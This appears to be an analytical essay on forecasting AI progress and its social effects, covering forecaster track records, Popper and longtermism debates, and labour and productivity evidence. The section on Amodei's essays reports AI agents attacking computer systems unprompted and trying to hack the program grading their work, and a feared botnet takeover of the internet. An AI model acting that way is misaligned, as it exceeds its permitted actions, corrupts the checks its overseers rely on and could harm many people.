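Forecasters who expected rapid progress have been more accurate about benchmarks, the standard tests of what AI systems can do. At the start of 2025, a group of volunteers predicted how AI would develop over the year. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the volunteers' combined forecast was about right on benchmark scores, too low on the growth of AI companies' revenue, and too high on how much the public would care about AI.

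Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes these volunteers mostly as junior AI professionals who worry about AI's dangers. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Their correct benchmark forecasts for 2025 show only that they judged the current trend well. For the 2030 forecast to be right too, the trend would have to continue, and the benchmarks would have to measure what it takes to do every human job.

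The best-known forecast of fast AI progress is *AI 2027*, a detailed story published in 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research and quickly become far more capable than people. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had earlier given 2027 as his median date for AI that could replace 99% of fully remote workers, meaning he thought it as likely as not by then. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on catastrophic risks, says in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that Kokotajlo's dates had moved later by the time he and his co-authors were writing *AI 2027*. By then 2027 was an illustrative early scenario, though many news outlets reported it as a precise prediction. The authors have since compared the story with events and judged that progress has been slower than it described.

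Forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, have changed even more than those of the researchers. Forethought reports that the average expected wait for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, fell from about 50 years to about 5 within a five-year period. The site's median date for "weakly general AI", an easier target, then moved later between 2025 and 2026. Forecasters who use evidence well should not be able to predict which way they will next revise their forecasts. A long run of revisions in one direction therefore suggests that the earlier forecasts gave too little weight to the chance of fast progress, or that forecasters were following the news.

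### Where forecasters really disagree

Published dates for advanced AI range from the present to the end of the century, but they refer to different milestones. The dates below come from Ord's essay, except for two from the 2024 survey of researchers.

| Forecaster | What is supposed to happen | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic (in 2025) | AI is smarter than almost all people at almost all things | 2026–2027 |
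| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI matches top experts at virtually all mental work | 2030 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | AI learns any white-collar job as easily as a person does | 2032 |
| Toby Ord | AI could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and doubles the pace of science and technology | 2038 |
| Surveyed researchers | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| Ege Erdil, co-founder of Epoch AI | AI can do all remote work | 2045 |
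| Surveyed researchers | Machines can do every occupation | 2098 |

Some of the spread comes only from differing definitions. An AI system could match experts at mental work years before robots could lay bricks, so Kokotajlo could be right about 2030 even if the surveyed researchers are right about 2042. Definitions matter even more for events that some people think have already happened. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers in which 22% said that AGI already exists and 4% said that nobody can ever build it. About 26% said that AI can already improve itself recursively, while 35% thought this was between three and 25 years away. The respondents were probably applying different standards to much the same systems.

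The disagreement between Erdil and the survey is harder to explain. Remote work is only part of all work, so machines cannot do every task before they can do all remote tasks. Yet Erdil's date for remote tasks is three years later than the survey's date for all tasks. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra all predicted the year in which AI could replace 99% of fully remote workers, and their median dates were very different. Since then Kokotajlo has moved his date later and Erdil has moved his earlier, so the two are now closer.

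Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel also disagreed widely on a single question, and a vague definition can't explain the disagreement. In a 2025 survey described in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of them put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous problems in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize.

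Single dates also make people seem further apart than they are. According to Forethought, Kokotajlo considers 2028 the most likely single year but thinks there is only a 27% chance that the event will have happened by then. His 80% range runs from 2027 to some time after 2050, and Ord's runs from three years to a hundred. Two people who believe the same probabilities may therefore stress different parts of the range, one saying that AI could transform the world within a few years and the other that it will more likely take ten or twenty. Ord concludes that most people should spread their forecasts widely, since well-informed people disagree so much and few of them are certain. That seems right for someone with no special knowledge of the subject, though the truth may lie outside the experts' range.

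Forecasters are divided about AI that does AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that AI systems are on track to automate most AI R&D within a few years, and possibly all of it. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies and universities in August and September 2025. Most expected AI to develop gradually from an assistant into an autonomous developer of AI. They disagreed about when this would happen and what would follow, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. Company researchers see unpublished results, but they have careers and money invested in rapid progress, so it is hard to know whose judgment to trust more.

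### What short-range scores can say about a century

Scoring forecasts over one to five years helps show which forecasters consistently expect progress too early or too late. It can also settle claims with deadlines, such as Amodei's 2025 statement that AI comparable to a whole country of highly intelligent people would almost certainly arrive by 2030.

These scores are much less useful for choosing between long-range forecasts. Someone who expects AI to do all remote work by 2030 and someone who expects it in 2045 may predict nearly the same benchmark results for next year, because they disagree about what happens after that. Their short-term forecasts would then score about equally well. Steady average progress also doesn't rule out sudden changes in particular abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of adding large numbers, which AI models became much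 better at once people prompted them to work step by step. Researchers still disagree about how predictable such jumps are.

There are also few independent tests. A forecaster who gets twenty benchmarks right in the same year has mostly made one correct judgment, about the general pace of progress, and it would take many more years to tell whether that was skill or luck. Success on benchmarks also may not carry over to forecasts about society. The volunteers of 2025 misjudged both revenue and public interest, even though they were forecasting only twelve months ahead.

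## Why uncertainty grows over a century

Nobody has scored a hundred-year forecast about AI, so the case for distrusting such forecasts rests partly on theoretical reasons to expect errors to grow as forecasts extend further into the future.

### Knowledge that nobody has yet

The philosopher Karl Popper thought he could prove that nobody can predict the course of history. His argument, in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), starts from two premises:

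1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper concluded that no science of history can predict revolutions the way astronomers predict eclipses. He was attacking "historicism", the belief that social scientists can find laws of history and use them to predict its course, and he had Marxism especially in mind.

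The first premise is hard to deny. Popper called the second the decisive step, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". For example, anyone who wrote down in 1890 what physicists would discover in 1905 would already have made the discovery. Popper gave a full proof in a later book, using a technique he credited to the computing pioneer Alan Turing.

Popper's argument that we can't know the content of future discoveries in advance is convincing, but forecasters often need to know much less than that. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues could forecast the falling costs of technologies without knowing which inventions would lower them. Someone about to toss a coin can correctly give heads a 50% chance without knowing how it will land. Popper's argument still allows for well-calibrated probabilities about when discoveries of some kind will come or what they will make possible.

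The conclusion also goes further than the premises, since knowledge could influence history strongly without determining all of it. Popper accepted this, writing that his argument refutes predictions only to the extent that the growth of knowledge affects the outcome, and that economists can still predict what will happen under stated conditions. The argument is therefore strong against a forecast of how people will work with machines that nobody has invented, but weak against a forecast of next century's coastlines.

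### Laws and trends

Vaden Masrani used Popper's argument against longtermism, the view that what we ought to do now depends mainly on how our actions affect the far future. Max Daniel, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, replied. Masrani summarises and answers the replies in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*.

Daniel pointed out that astronomers and climate scientists do make long-run predictions. He argued that social and economic developments are unpredictable in Popper's sense, yet nobody concludes that we should stop planning for them. In his view, predicting when dangerous AI will arrive is harder than predicting the climate of 2100, but the same kind of problem. AI forecasters can extend current trends, as climate forecasters do, for instance by working out when a given amount of compute would become affordable if chips kept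 improving at their usual rate.

Masrani answers that climate forecasts use physical laws, while AI forecasts use trends. Physical laws hold everywhere and always, so astronomers can say that Halley's Comet will return in 2061. Trends stop, so it would be silly to predict that a child who grows one foot in her first year and two feet in her second will be fifty feet tall at fifty.

The distinction is real, but climate forecasts also depend on how much fuel people burn, which no law of physics determines. Climate scientists therefore forecast the warming for a given path of emissions, which is the conditional kind of prediction that Popper allowed. Someone forecasting AI can also predict what will follow if chips keep improving. But while physics connects carbon dioxide to temperature, no known law connects the world's compute to wages, family life or the power of governments.

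Masrani is right that trends stop, but a forecaster can allow for this by estimating the probability that a trend will end each year.

### How small yearly risks add up

A forecast may depend on a premise, such as that most adults will keep working for a living. If the chance that something overturns the premise is *f* every year, whatever happened in earlier years, the premise survives *T* years with probability (1 − *f*)^*T*. If *f* is 1%, it survives a century with probability 0.99^100, or about 0.37.

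| Yearly chance of being overturned | Survives 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 2% | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 5% | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

People are bad at working out how a yearly risk accumulates over a century. Tetlock and colleagues describe two common shortcuts, using a 1% yearly risk of nuclear war as their example. Some people add the hundred yearly risks and conclude that war is certain within the century. Others in effect average them and say the risk is 1%. If the years are independent, the correct answer is 63.4%.

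The table is useful only to someone who has some idea which row applies. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) estimates the yearly chance that the world changes so much that historical trends no longer apply. One of its methods uses answers from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the 2022 contest whose participants underestimated AI progress, and gives a range of 0.05% to 0.7%. At 0.2%, a middle value, the cumulative chance of such a change would reach 50% after about 350 years.

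The paper nevertheless assumes a rate of 2% a year, ten times as high. At that rate, the chance that a forecast's premises still hold falls to 50% after about 34 years. The paper gives two reasons for exceeding the tournament's range. The tournament questions covered only catastrophe and very fast economic growth, and the world might also change beyond recognition in other ways. Trends can also become useless for judging a policy without any catastrophe. Both are good reasons for a higher rate, but neither supports 2% in particular. The premises of a century-long forecast would have an 82% chance of holding at 0.2% a year and a 13% chance at 2%, and the choice between these rates is largely a matter of judgment.

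The assumption that the years are independent matters too. Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, points out that an event with a fixed but unknown rate becomes less likely the longer it fails to occur, because its absence suggests that the rate is low. For example, suppose the premise's yearly chance of failing is equally likely to be 0.2% or 1.8%. The average is 1%, but the probability that the premise survives a century is the average of 0.82 and 0.16, or 0.49, compared with 0.37 if the rate were known to be 1%. If the premise did survive the century, the probability that the lower rate was the true one would be 83%. Uncertainty about a constant rate always raises the chance of long survival. That chance would be lower if the rate rose over time, as it might if technological progress accelerates.

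### Stories with many steps

Forecasts of AI's effects often describe a sequence of events, such as AI learning to do office work, companies adopting it, wages falling, and governments responding. If a sequence has ten steps and each has a 90% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the whole sequence has a probability of 0.9^10, or about 35%. At 80% a step, the probability is about 11%.

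This calculation doesn't need the steps to be independent, because each 90% already assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Independence matters if the forecaster judged each step separately. The probability that all ten steps happen could then be as high as 90%, if the same circumstances would cause them all, or as low as zero, if exactly one step always fails. Steps in a story about AI probably tend to succeed together, since very capable AI would make most of them more likely. In that case, multiplying the separate figures gives too low an answer.

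Even if a scenario doesn't unfold as described, the outcome it predicts may still happen. There may be dozens of ways for machines to end up doing most paid work by 2126, and a forecaster who gives one of them a 35% chance should add the chances of the others. Multiplying the probabilities of a scenario's steps is therefore a strong argument against believing detailed scenarios but a much weaker one against broad forecasts. Compounding the yearly chance that events overturn a premise has the same limit, because a forecast that loses its support may still come true for some other reason.

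### Early accidents and slow variables

Some sceptics think long-range forecasting is impossible because small accidents can have enormous consequences. The standard example is weather simulation, where a tiny error in the starting data grows and makes the forecast worthless within weeks. Tarsney notes that if human societies behave like this in the respects that matter, nobody could measure the present accurately enough to predict the far future.

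In a system where errors grow by a constant factor in each period, better measurement helps little. Suppose, for illustration, that the error in some description of society doubled every five years. Measuring the present ten times more accurately would extend the useful forecast by less than 17 years. Over a hundred years, the starting error would double twenty times, growing by a factor of about a million.

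Accidents can also last because people build on them, which is called "path dependence". For example, once millions of people had learned to type on one English keyboard layout, switching to another became difficult. Someone forecasting AI's effects would similarly have to guess which early choices by companies and legislators will become hard to reverse.

Some things can be predicted even in a chaotic system. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on 1 July 2060, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Similarly, Tetlock and colleagues note that engineers can't say exactly when a house on a hillside will slide down, but they can estimate how the slope and type of soil raise the risk. The spread of nuclear weapons is a slow-moving variable of this kind, and their specialists partly foresaw it.

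There are also hard constraints. Everyone who will be 90 in 2110 was born by 2020, so the number of births up to then limits how many people can be that age, barring errors in the records. The speed of light and limits on energy will constrain machines as well as people.

These replies show that some things a century ahead can be known. However, such constraints leave a huge range of outcomes open, and many of the things people most want to know about a society with advanced AI, such as who will hold power, do not obviously change slowly. Some variables may also have changed slowly only because the people driving them acted slowly.

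### Forecasts that people act on

Forecasts about society, unlike forecasts of a comet's path, can change what they predict, because people change their plans when they hear them. A warning can prevent the disaster it describes, and a prediction that a bank will fail can cause the failure by making customers withdraw their money. In 2026, people in the AI industry published two forecasts intended to change what would happen.

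The July open letter "Pacing the Frontier" has 1,224 signatories from leading AI companies, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, which includes the full text. According to the letter, the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories find it "hard to predict exactly how much" this would speed up progress, but see a real risk that AI will advance faster than people can understand or control. Fortune (2026) reports that they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. As Mowshowitz notes, the letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories wanted the means to slow down later, which makes sense even for someone who doesn't trust any particular forecast of how fast AI will advance.

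In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and called for slower progress now. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He also cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the program grading their work. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and might do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

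Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each AI company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. He thought even "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well.

If no such botnet appears by September 2027, Amodei may have been wrong about the danger, or companies may have averted it by taking his advice, and nobody could tell which from the outcome alone. A forecaster can reduce this problem by giving two probabilities, one assuming nobody acts and one assuming people take the recommended steps. But only one of these conditions will come about, so nobody will be able to check the other forecast directly.

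It is also hard to predict how people will respond to a warning. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with Amodei and promised to admit outside evaluators too. Elon Musk also endorsed the call, but thought that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from public use. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. The belief that AI will be enormously powerful can thus lead people either to slow down or to hurry.

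By November, some of what Amodei wanted had begun. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic was working with embedded evaluators and that a White House accord with AI companies had recommended similar steps, though this doesn't show that his first essay caused the accord. Amodei now proposed laws, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He thinks the choices of developers and governments change how dangerous AI is, so the odds are not fixed. If he is right, forecasting AI's effects requires forecasting those choices.

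Forecasts made to influence people may also be dishonest. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) observes that Anthropic was leading the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive called for the industry to slow down. A slowdown could protect a leader's position, and talk of very powerful AI could attract investors. These incentives are a reason to look for evidence from people with less at stake, but they do not show that the forecast is false.

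A forecast that changes the outcome it predicts can still be accurate if the forecaster knows how people will react. Suppose a disaster has a 30% chance if nobody publishes a forecast, and publishing a probability *p* lowers that chance by half of *p*. The forecast that remains true after publication satisfies *p* = 0.30 − 0.5*p*, so *p* is 20%. This calculation is possible because the example specifies the reaction exactly, but the people who will react to a forecast about 2126 include several generations not yet born.

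### No precedent to count

Forecasters normally start from a base rate, but a technology without precedent has none. They usually turn to a broader class of similar events instead, and their forecast then depends on which class they choose. A forecaster who groups AI with electricity will expect decades of gradual adoption, while one who groups it with the appearance of human beings will expect far more drastic change and have only one past case to learn from.

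Estimates can vary enormously when there is nothing to count. Tarsney cites work by Anders Sandberg and colleagues on how often intelligent civilisations arise in the universe, where plausible estimates span more than 200 orders of magnitude. Forecasts about AI are less uncertain than that, because people can observe today's systems. But Tarsney notes that most of today's worrying threats to human survival were unimaginable a hundred years ago. A careful forecaster in 1926 could not have given them even an inaccurate probability, because she would not have known they were missing from her list of possible futures.

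Tarsney knows of no collection of forecasts looking more than a century ahead that would show how accurate such forecasts are. He finds few historical examples of anyone successfully predicting things even a century ahead. A possible exception is the founder of a family fortune, who may foresee fairly well that an investment will benefit distant heirs.

Forecasters can often find base rates for parts of a question, such as how long households took to adopt earlier machines, and can sometimes set rough bounds on the rest. Tarsney puts the present risk of a catastrophe that ends civilisation at no more than 1% a year. The most pessimistic academic estimate he found was Martin Rees's 50% chance that humanity will not survive the century, or about 0.7% a year. Such bounds are useful, but they are people's judgments and can't be checked against a record of past cases.

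### Can we ignore the far future?

Tarsney built a mathematical model to test the argument that people need not take the far future into account if nobody can forecast it. The philosopher G. E. Moore came close to making this argument in 1903, when he wrote that no rational person would guide a choice by forecasts reaching beyond a few centuries.

He imagines a charity with a million dollars. It can fund public health in poor countries, which he estimates would add 10,000 years of healthy life, or it can try to reduce the risk of human extinction, for instance by funding research on pandemics. He sets the value of the public-health grant at 1 and asks when the other grant is worth more.

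The second grant slightly raises the probability that civilisation still exists a thousand years from now, when Tarsney's "far future" begins. After that, events may cancel this difference. A catastrophe could destroy civilisation anyway, or, if humanity has died out, another intelligent species could evolve and take its place. Tarsney assumes that such events happen at a constant yearly rate, λ, so the chance that the difference still exists after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). This nearly matches the survival formula above, so at 1% a year, the chance of lasting a century is again 0.37.

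In the simpler version, humanity never leaves the Solar System. The expected value of the second grant is then

EV = *p* × *v* × ∫ e^(−λ*t*) d*t*, which is approximately *p* × *v* / λ.

Here *v* is the yearly value of civilisation, which Tarsney sets at six billion years of healthy life per calendar year, or 600,000 in units of the public-health grant's value. The survival grant raises the chance of survival by *p*. Tarsney deliberately sets *p* low by supposing that all of humanity, working on nothing else for a thousand years, could raise the chance by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that work, so *p* is 2 × 10^−14. Multiplying *p* by *v* gives 0.000000012. The survival grant is worth more only if λ is below that number, which means cancelling events would have to be rarer than one in 80 million years.

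In the other version, humanity settles the stars at a tenth of the speed of light, and each star supports 300 million people. The number of stars within reach grows roughly with the cube of time, so long-lasting differences are worth far more.

| Yearly rate of cancelling events | Value if humanity stays in the Solar System | Value if humanity settles the stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
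| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.0003 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,200 |

The break-even rate in this version is 0.000135 a year, or about one event in 7,400 years. Tarsney thinks it is plausible, but far from obvious, that the true rate is lower. The break-even rates depend heavily on his cautious inputs. If a million dollars improved the odds of survival by one in ten billion and the Solar System came to support a hundred times as much value as today, the break-even rate without space settlement would rise to 0.006 a year.

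The 1% and 2% in the earlier arithmetic cannot be used as λ in this model, because they are rates at which the premises of a forecast fail, whereas λ is the rate at which the effect of an action disappears. Extinction would be permanent however badly people had forecast the world it prevented. Someone who cannot predict anything about daily life in the year 4000 can still have good reason to think it matters whether anyone is alive then. Unreliable forecasts therefore do not by themselves show that we may ignore the far future. They are a bigger problem for plans to reform institutions or values, because later generations can undo a reform or achieve it without our help, unless society has entered a state of lock-in.

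Tarsney's case for longtermism becomes stronger once he allows for uncertainty about the rate. He thinks a probability below one in a thousand would be overconfident, both for space settlement and, if settlement happens, for a rate of one event per million years or lower. Those two chances alone make the survival grant worth at least 47 times as much as the public-health grant. But the result depends on a tiny chance of an enormous benefit, and Tarsney worries that accepting it means taking expected-value reasoning to fanatical extremes. He also assumes that people should maximise expected total welfare and can attach exact probabilities to everything relevant. Someone who rejects either assumption, or rejects expected-value reasoning at such extremes, can reject the conclusion without disputing the mathematics.

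Eric Schwitzgebel raises a more basic difficulty in *The Meta-Epistemic Objection to Longtermism* (2024). He argues that every action has so many possible good and bad consequences that nobody can be justified in expecting any action available now to have a non-negligible good effect a billion or more years from now. In terms of Tarsney's model, he doubts that anyone can know that *p* is greater than zero. Research on pandemics might prevent an outbreak, or it might teach somebody how to start one. If nobody can tell which effect is larger, multiplying *p* by the value of an astronomically large future gives no guidance, however slowly the effects fade. Tarsney's model can't resolve this difficulty because he assumes from the start that *p* is positive.

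A longtermist can reply that the good and bad possibilities rarely balance exactly, and that even a small difference matters a lot when so much is at stake. But Schwitzgebel argues that we have no justified belief about which outweighs the other, however large the stakes. His objection seems strong over the billion-year horizon he discusses. It is much weaker over a single century, because people can sometimes trace how a safer laboratory or a treaty would reduce a particular danger in that time. Thorstad (2021), in *The scope of longtermism*, takes a position between the two, suggesting that the best action for the long-term future is the best action overall in fewer situations than many longtermists suppose.

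## Why AI capabilities do not settle AI's effects on society

Even if we knew that by 2050 AI would review contracts as well as lawyers do, we still wouldn't know how many lawyers would have jobs, what legal advice would cost or who would have grown richer. Several things have to happen before a working AI system changes society, and most of them could have more than one outcome.

To replace a lawyer, an AI system has to cost less than the lawyer, including the cost of setting it up, checking its work and paying for its mistakes. Cost alone can rule out most uses. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) cites an estimate by Svanberg and colleagues that only 23% of the tasks computer vision could take over would be worth automating. Even if the system is cheaper, law firms still have to adopt it and reorganise their work around it. If a senior partner reads every contract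 before it goes out, faster drafting mostly means that more contracts wait for the partner's review.

The law may require a person to sign legal work done by AI, or make the firm liable for the AI's errors. Lawyers who fear for their income may lobby for such rules, and clients who want cheap advice may lobby against them. Clients get the gains from using AI if competition pushes fees down. Otherwise the gains go to the owners of law firms, the remaining lawyers or the company that sells the AI, and taxes can redistribute the money. The same capability could give poor people legal help for the first time or mainly enrich a few shareholders.

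### Electric motors in American factories

The economic historian Paul David made electric power the standard example of a technology whose effects came slowly. According to David (1990), electric motors accounted for less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and 3% of homes had electric light. Far-sighted engineers already expected electricity to transform factories and homes, but both figures took roughly two more decades to reach 50%.

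In a steam-powered factory, heavy overhead shafts and belts carried power from the engine to the machines. David and Wright (1999) explain in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that owners held their factories back by at first using each electric motor to turn a section of the old shafting, which drove a whole group of machines. This "group drive" left the building and the order of work largely unchanged.

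The larger gains came from "unit drive", in which every machine had its own motor. A factory without overhead shafts could have lighter walls and a single storey. Managers could place machines in the order materials passed through them, and change one department without stopping the others. But the old factories still worked, so replacing them was rarely profitable. Most firms switched only when they built new plants during the investment boom of the 1920s.

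Total factor productivity in manufacturing, the ratio of output to the labour and capital used, grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades before 1919, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Extrapolating from the figures of 1910 would not have predicted this acceleration. It reached 13 of the 14 main groups of industries, which suggests a common cause.

Electricity was only part of that cause. Factory power became much cheaper after about 1914, partly because utilities had largely escaped regulation by town governments and could build regional networks. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier. Employers responded by hiring more selectively and keeping workers longer. High schools were also producing graduates who could learn one factory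 routine after another. Understanding electric motors in 1899 would have given an engineer no reason to forecast the immigration laws.

Britain shows how much these other conditions mattered. By the late 1930s its factories were about as electrified as America's, but total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by only 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937, up from 0.6% before 1914. David and Wright attribute much of the gap with America to labour markets, management and schooling.

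The case shows that a long delay is possible, but not how long AI will take. David (1989) warned that the comparison between computers and electric generators has many limitations if taken very literally. David and Wright later thought it fair to use the case to say that it was too early to be disappointed with computers, but they did not think it showed that a surge in productivity must come, or when.

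AI's effects could arrive faster than those of electric motors. Office workers can use a chatbot on the computers they already have, whereas factory owners needed new buildings to get the full benefit of electricity. AI might also help firms plan their reorganisation, which motors could not do. And latecomers can catch up quickly once others have made the mistakes, as Britain did when it built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933. But electricity became the standard example because its eventual benefits were so large. Technologies that never produced such large benefits are easier to forget, so the comparison may make AI's eventual success look more certain than it is.

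### Much more code, slightly more software

Even counting who uses AI is difficult. The US Census Bureau regularly surveys firms about it, and Employ America reports that 3.7% of firms said they used AI in September 2023. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) notes that the Bureau changed its question in November 2025, so a jump in reported use at that point may come from the new wording. Surveys of American workers in 2024 and 2025 found that close to half used generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The two kinds of survey measure different things. An accountant may use a chatbot at a firm that does not report using AI, and a corner shop counts as much as a bank in a share of firms.

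Programming is a better place to look for effects, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, 2026) followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website where people store code and work on it together. They used public records and internal Microsoft records to work out when each programmer began using AI tools. They then compared that person with a similarly active programmer in the same week one year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

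The table gives the combined effect of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone. A "commit" is a recorded batch of changes, a "pull request" is a request for colleagues to review changes, and a "release" is a finished version for users.

| What the programmers produced | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
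| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

AI's effect shrinks at every stage from writing code to releasing a product. Demirer and colleagues also studied four software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps rose from mid-2025, though only barely in one marketplace. Total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not increase in any of the four.

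The researchers can't tell whether the extra apps were poor or whether users hadn't found them yet. They also couldn't see software that companies write for their own use, so they may have missed gains there. And because the tools weren't assigned at random, some programmers may have started using them just as they began a busy project. Matching people on their previous 12 weeks of activity reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Still, busy new projects would not easily explain why the effect on code was so much larger than on releases.

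Their explanation is that people still have to review code and prepare releases, and that more code is a poor substitute for this work. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If AI's output is *A*, human effort is *H*, and *a* is the weight on AI, a standard formula for total output is

*Y* = [*a* × *A*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − *a*) × *H*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

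Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which makes the inner exponents −3 and the outer one −1/3. Suppose the weights are equal and *A* and *H* both start at 1, so output is 1. Doubling *A* raises output to 1.21. Making *A* infinite raises it only to 1.26, because human effort has become the bottleneck. A better AI would then raise output only slightly unless it also took over the reviewing.

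The gains may also depend on who uses the tools. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports on a study of about 160,000 programmers, in which less experienced programmers used AI the most but only experienced ones became more productive.

### The dispute over young workers

If AI can do much of a junior employee's work, employers might stop hiring juniors. The most closely watched evidence comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* uses records from the payroll company ADP to track the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million employees in any month. It ranks occupations by how much of the work language models could help with or do.

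There is no sign of widespread job losses in the sample. Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, total employment rose by about 6%, and employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI rose by about 4%. But the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths, while it grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the more exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed jobs (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15%. It came mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, with little sign of extra dismissals, and was concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks.

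Other researchers have looked for the same damage and not found it. According to *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026), Fairlie and Wu found no significant relative rise in unemployment among recent US college graduates. Ando and colleagues, using job advertisements from 110 economies, found a relative decline in openings for AI-exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release, but it was not significantly stronger for junior posts than for senior ones.

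These results may be compatible. If a graduate who wanted to be a programmer works in a hotel instead, employment in an exposed occupation is lower, but she isn't unemployed. The ADP clients in the sample are also larger than typical firms, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the gap is smaller in national surveys.

AI may not have caused the gap. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming says that junior hiring seems to have begun falling about six months before ChatGPT appeared, and he suspects remote work. Beginners who work from home are harder to supervise and teach, so a firm with many remote staff might prefer experienced people.

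Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, tested this with records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the US, the UK, Canada and Australia. The jobs that suit remote work are mostly the same jobs that suit AI, with a rank correlation of 0.77 (a perfect match would be 1). Taken separately, each kind of exposure predicts that by 2025 the junior share of new hires fell roughly five percentage points more in occupations that were two standard deviations more exposed. When Lambert and Schindler included both in the same calculation, the remote-work effect remained and the AI effect often became statistically indistinguishable from zero.

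Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap they found persists when they allow for remote work, and that it kept widening into 2026. They also acknowledge that it shrinks when they allow for education and that some differences between the occupations predate ChatGPT. They do not claim to have measured what AI caused. AI has probably had some effect on junior hiring, but the size of that effect is unclear. Lambert and Schindler's data stop in 2025, before the newest agents could have had much influence.

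In mid-2026, Rost and Stephany asked managers of 1,435 German firms to imagine a lasting need for extra staff, and randomly told some that the tasks were standardised and others that they required judgment. Managers told that the tasks required judgment were 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring a beginner. Before reading the scenario, managers had said they expected AI to reduce their hiring of beginners and, to a lesser extent, of experienced workers. These are stated intentions, and firms may act differently when they have a vacancy to fill.

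Five and a half years of payroll records from one country have not been enough to establish how one technology, already in use, affected one age group. Anyone forecasting AI's effects on work in 2126 has to predict the kind of effect that economists struggle to measure even after it has happened.

### Growth forecasts from the same facts

Economists who agree on what today's AI can do still disagree enormously about growth. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, estimated that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. Erdil, who thinks this far too low, rebuilds the estimate from its inputs:

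1. Language models could affect about 20% of tasks in the US, weighted by wages.
2. It would be worth automating 23% of those, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks.
3. Automation would save about 30% of the labour cost of these tasks. Labour is about half of their total cost, so the total saving is about 15%.
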